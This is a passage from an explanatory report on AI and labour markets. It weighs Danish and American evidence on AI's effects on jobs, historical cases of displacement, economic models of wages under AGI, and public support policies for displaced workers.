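*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out any effect larger than 2 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in earnings between people and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not. Employers reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as checking AI's output. Some adopters moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

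The Danish and American results can both be right, partly because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If a typical workplace employed a fifth fewer of them and kept everyone else, its total hours would fall by less than 2 per cent, a change too small for the Danish data to detect. The American study also finds little change in pay and no general loss of jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard compare AI adopters with non-adopters in exposed occupations. If every employer of accountants hired fewer trainees because it expected AI to do their work, the two groups would look alike. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with others, so they would detect such a general drop in hiring, but they could also mistake another problem in those occupations for the effect of AI. The Danish data also end earlier, before the American gap reached its present size.

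An earlier version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also reports no effect in early-career jobs, which is harder to reconcile with the American gap. Denmark may differ from the United States, or education and remote work may explain more of the gap than AI does.

### Newcomers first

If the American result holds up, it strengthens the finding from English bootmaking that a trade can shrink because young people stop entering it. The bottle blowers' employers, by contrast, trained apprentices for a craft that was already dying. Firms in occupations exposed to AI now seem to be cutting entry-level hiring before they dismiss anyone. This spares current workers, but it makes the loss hard to see because firms don't announce the jobs they choose not to advertise.

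The result also contrasts with the past. Liu and colleagues followed each age group through successive censuses and found that older workers lost the most when technology took over their tasks, probably because their skills belonged to an older way of working. AI seems to do better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from years of practice, so experience has protected workers until now. That protection may not last if AI learns experienced workers' tasks too.

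Older workers who do lose their jobs still seem to suffer most. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman's economists found AI layoffs were hurting workers aged 35 and over the most. Telephone operators over 25 were likewise the most likely to stop working altogether when dial telephones arrived.

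## Whether workers displaced by AI would find comparable work and support

Economists who expect displaced workers to find new jobs usually reason from history. Machines have taken over human work for two centuries, and most people who want a job still have one. The reasoning has five steps, and each step held in some past trades and failed in others.

| Step | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
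| Cheaper output raises demand | Newspapers added pages once they had Linotypes | Builders did not use more stone once planers cut it |
| Other employers hire | Restaurants and offices took on young women when telephone exchanges stopped hiring | Almost nothing replaced spinning in English villages |
| New tasks appear | Railways, heavy industry and offices after about 1850 | Britain in the 1820s, when weavers had few other openings |
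| People do the new tasks better than machines | Running a Linotype | Retyping journalists' copy, once computers could take it directly |
| Displaced workers can get the new jobs | Compositors learned the Linotype in their own offices | Bottle blowers lived in towns with a single glassworks |

Cheaper output, hiring elsewhere and new tasks are all sources of jobs, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of another. But they help a displaced worker only if people still do those jobs better or more cheaply than machines, and if that worker can get one.

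### Cheaper services and new firms

AI should make many office services cheaper, and buyers will want more of some of them. A small firm that cannot afford a lawyer today may order contracts once they cost a tenth as much, but it will not need more payroll calculations just because they are cheaper. As with machine-made cloth, the number of jobs also depends on how much of the work is left to people. If AI cuts the time a lawyer spends on a contract from ten hours to one, clients need to order ten times as many to keep the same lawyers busy.

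New firms are another possible source of jobs. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at the company micro1, used US Census records to compare jobs at new and existing firms while computers were spreading. From 1982 to 1998, new firms added about 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million a year. By 1998, firms that had hired their first employee in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people, or 42 per cent of all employees.

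In industries that faced more automation patents, employment at existing firms had already fallen behind by 1982. New firms seem to have made up part of the gap by 1998, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true gain could be zero. Esposito and Zhang expect losses to come before gains with AI too, so early figures would exaggerate the lasting damage. In their model, a sudden jump in what AI can do cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once. If the same jump is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a per cent and recover after about seven years.

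Their census figures count jobs without following individual workers, so they don't show whether a clerk whom a bank dismissed in 1982 was among those a new firm hired in 1990. A new firm starts with no employees, so it can only add jobs in its first year, and existing firms can have a net loss of jobs even without new machines. For AI, Esposito and Zhang found no difference in job losses or gains between more and less exposed industries up to early 2026. Their model predicts this, but they concede that the data would look the same if AI had not affected employment. So far the evidence of new firms comes from business applications and registrations, which recent studies find are 10 to 20 per cent higher in industries where AI suits the work of starting a company.

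### New tasks and the power to share in them

New kinds of work have been plentiful over the long run. The economist David Autor and colleagues, cited by Esposito and Zhang, estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But these titles spread slowly. In 1990 only 3.8 per cent of American labour went into titles added during the 1980s. In 2000, when a typist who had lost her job at 45 in 1980 would have been 65, the share for titles added during the 1990s was 11.4 per cent. The first mass-market personal computers had appeared 23 years earlier.

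Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks depend on which technologies firms and governments choose to develop, and that workers benefit only if they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. After about 1850, in their account, new technologies gave people work in design, repair, maintenance and offices, while more workers won the vote and unions won the right to negotiate. AI could similarly give a nurse or an electrician better information for solving problems, which would make their work more valuable. Employers could also use it to replace some workers and monitor the rest minute by minute, which would weaken workers' bargaining position.

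Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in 2024 that firms had so far used AI mainly to automate. In more recent surveys, firms mostly report using it to help workers with their tasks, which is closer to what the two economists prefer. But a firm that uses AI to help its clerks may later need fewer of them.

The history of American unions supports only part of their argument about power. Compositors and bottle blowers both had unions, but only the compositors had a skill that employers still wanted. Bargaining power can win workers a larger share of the gains from work they still do. It helps them much less once their employer no longer needs them, unless the employer needs their consent to bring in the machine, as New York's publishers did in 1974.

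Other economists expect displaced workers to recover much as they have before. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues model an economy where AI depends on data that workers produce in their jobs, so firms that automate still need people. When they simulated twenty years in which the cost of adopting AI fell by 90 per cent and exposure to it rose ninefold, long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5 per cent because workers retrained. That result depends on AI continuing to need workers' data as much as it does now. Low unemployment also does not mean that people found comparable work, since a handloom weaver earning a third of his old pay still had a job.

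Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public. The economists gave a 61 per cent chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, yet mostly forecast an economy close to past trends. The experts expected that if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs, to AI. So even people who expect a fairly normal future think some displaced workers would not find other work if AI became that capable. The experts disagreed more about what such AI would do to the economy than about how fast it would arrive.

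### When AI can do the new work too

History is a poor guide to an economy in which machines can do everything, because no past machine came close. In a letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion with a modern model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, a new job is a new combination of old basic tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new job, for example, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. An AGI could therefore do a new job as soon as someone invented it.

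In this model, production needs all the basic tasks in roughly balanced amounts. While machines can do only some of them, the rest depend on a limited supply of people, so adding machines makes people's work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in machines. If machines become able to do most tasks before owners have built enough machines, some people must do work that machines could do, and they earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

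Their starting figures show how close this point could be. The economy has 4.6 units of capital (machines, buildings and computers) for each unit of labour, and machines can do 61 per cent of tasks. If capital stayed at that level, wages would reach their floor once machines could do 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82 per cent. The floor is a little over a third of the starting wage. Their four simulations differ mainly in speed:

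| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2 per cent a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, after which many hard tasks remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

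With the same figures, wages keep rising in the long run if some tasks always remain for people and machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year and almost all of it becomes income from capital. The model has a single typical household that owns all the capital, so the collapse in wages does not make that household poor, but a clerk who owns no shares would have only the wage.

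Restrepo (2025) also assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. AI eventually takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. It may leave other work to people, such as hospitality or live performance, because computing power is worth more elsewhere. In either case, nobody pays a person more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If an AI system could do an accountant's work for $30,000 of computing a year, the accountant could not earn more than $30,000 a year. Output grows with computing power while wages stay within that limit, so workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

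Yet Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because otherwise they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument applies only to workers' combined earnings, so some could lose heavily while others gained. It also assumes that workers need nothing scarce except their own skill. In Korinek and Suh's model they also need capital, which by its figures costs about three times as much to rent after wages collapse, so workers in a zone without AI could not afford their old equipment. Restrepo accepts that other scarce resources weaken the argument, but expects AI to help increase their supply.

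Restrepo also distinguishes two paths to that economy. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better methods, jobs disappear suddenly, and people whose work AI cannot yet do earn a temporary premium, as handloom weavers did around 1800.

Both models depend on AI becoming able to do physical and social work, not only office work. Korinek and Suh add that a society could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep rising even after machines became able to do everything.

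### Savings, age, skills and place

Well short of that point, the same job loss can hurt one person far more than another. Savings let people wait for a suitable job or learn new work, which some handloom weavers could not afford to do. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews the modern evidence, which shows that savings help people through a job loss but do little for their later pay. In one study it cites, severance worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their wages.

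Age matters more for whether displaced workers find another job at all. Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to do so than those aged 35 to 44. Transferable skills modestly reduce the loss of pay. When 10 percentage points more of a worker's skills transfer to other occupations, the loss is 1 to 4 per cent smaller. In Sweden, displaced workers in thinly populated areas lose considerably more than similar workers in dense ones, much as glassblowers in one-factory towns did.

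Manning and Aguirre rank 356 occupations, which cover 96 per cent of American workers, from 0 to 100 on an index that gives equal weight to savings, age, transferable skills and local population density. They compare this ranking with a measure of how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up.

Most workers who are highly exposed to AI are fairly well placed to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations, such as marketing management and financial analysis, that rank above the median for ability to adapt. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, are both in the most exposed quarter and in the quarter least able to adapt. If exposure and the ability to adapt were unrelated, the share would be about 6 per cent.

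All of the 6.1 million work in ten occupations, led by general office clerks (2.5 million) and secretaries (1.7 million). The total depends heavily on the cut-off of 25. Office clerks rank just below it, at 22, and the total would fall to 3.6 million if they ranked above it. In the summary of another version of the study, a book chapter that covers 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre put the number at 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent. Clerical workers are the most vulnerable in both versions.

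Neither number is a forecast of job losses. The index also relies on evidence from people who lost jobs while most similar jobs survived. Marketing managers get the top score of 100 partly because their skills suit many other occupations, but those skills would be worth less if AI also affected those occupations. Manning and Aguirre also point out that displaced clerks might crowd into child care and change the prospects of people already working there. Because the index describes occupations, it would not show that a particular marketing manager had debts and no savings.

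### Public support then and now

Displaced workers today can usually claim more help than spinners or weavers could, and the money comes from a much wider group of people.

| Workers | Main support | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| English spinners and threshers, up to the 1830s | Poor relief | Ratepayers in the same parish |
| American bottle blowers, 1909 | $7 a week for unemployed married men | Union members still at work |
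| Printers at two New York newspapers, 1974 | Jobs for life | Their employers |
| Swedish workers since the 1980s | Retraining and help with finding work | The state |
| American workers today | Unemployment insurance, normally for up to 26 weeks | Employers, through payroll taxes |

Parishes and unions had to pay the most support when their own people were earning the least. A national government can keep paying after a whole trade has collapsed because it can tax the industries and places that gain from the machine.

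American unemployment insurance dates from 1935, too late for the factory workers Lubin surveyed in 1928. About a third of them were out of work for six months or more, and today's benefits would have run out before those workers found jobs. In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and allow benefits to last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

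That threshold suits a recession better than slow displacement. In Chequer and colleagues' model, long-run unemployment never reaches 8.5 per cent. The 10 million jobs in Karger and colleagues' survey could disappear without raising the unemployment rate much, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Existing rules also require a record of earnings, which excludes most young people whom firms never hired. Early evidence on AI suggests young people are losing out first.

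Retraining was the most popular remedy among economists in the same survey, with 72 per cent supporting it for workers affected by AI, compared with 37 per cent for a universal basic income and 14 per cent for a job guarantee. The general public supported all three. Retraining has a mixed record and often reaches few people, as in Sweden. A course can also prepare someone for a job that AI is about to change.

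Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, may help older workers more. Karger and colleagues cite a study of wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost jobs to imports. In that study, the insurance shortened unemployment by almost four months and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. The programme stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

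*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives an economic reason, apart from fairness, to support displaced workers. Workers who move to lower-paid jobs spend less, which reduces sales across all firms. With ten equal firms, one that dismisses workers bears only a tenth of the sales lost, so each firm automates more than is good for the firms as a group. This problem shrinks as the new jobs pay better. According to the paper, displaced workers have consistently failed to regain their full former pay, and retraining and wage insurance would reduce the loss.

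Governments have not always helped displaced workers, even when they could afford to. In 1835 a member of Parliament asked for weavers to receive the £20 million that had been granted to slave owners, a sum equal to about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. Shared among 240,000 weavers, it would have come to £83 each, more than five years' pay at the 1830 rate. Parliament did not give weavers the money. Few of them could vote, whereas many slave owners had seats or friends in Parliament.

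Paying $50,000 a year to each of 10 million displaced people would cost the United States $500 billion, less than 2 per cent of its national income. If AI raised output as much as Korinek and Suh's model implies, the cost would soon be negligible. But most of the new income would go to owners of capital, and a government would have to choose to tax it. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Owners of capital would have strong reasons to oppose both, and the money to do so. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) notes that American union membership is at a historic low, and proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining so that displaced workers gain an organised voice as well as an income.

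### Losing more than an income

Hertel-Fernandez recalls that about 75 years ago the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, imagined a man who had lost his job to a machine asking "what am I supposed to use for money?" Public support can provide that money, but it cannot give people back the use of a craft, the respect that came with it or control over their working day.

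People can lose these things without losing their jobs, as Fleet Street's retrained compositors felt they had. A translator who now corrects AI drafts instead of writing may keep the same job title and salary, so earnings records would not show a loss. Employers who use AI to track each task could take away autonomy from people whose jobs are otherwise safe.

Restrepo describes another loss, one that no past machine caused. Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, and people know that others depend on what they do. If AI could do everything important, people would no longer be needed in this way, even if they still had well-paid jobs.

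These losses are hard to weigh against money. Most of the evidence is testimony and interviews, often from people proud of a trade they had spent years learning. Telephone operators had no such craft to lose, and the shoe factories may have raised the status of the poorer families whose sons they hired. The losses also depend on how employers introduce a machine. Sydney's pressmen still used their own judgement on the new presses, and an employer who brings in AI can also choose to leave the judgement to the workers.
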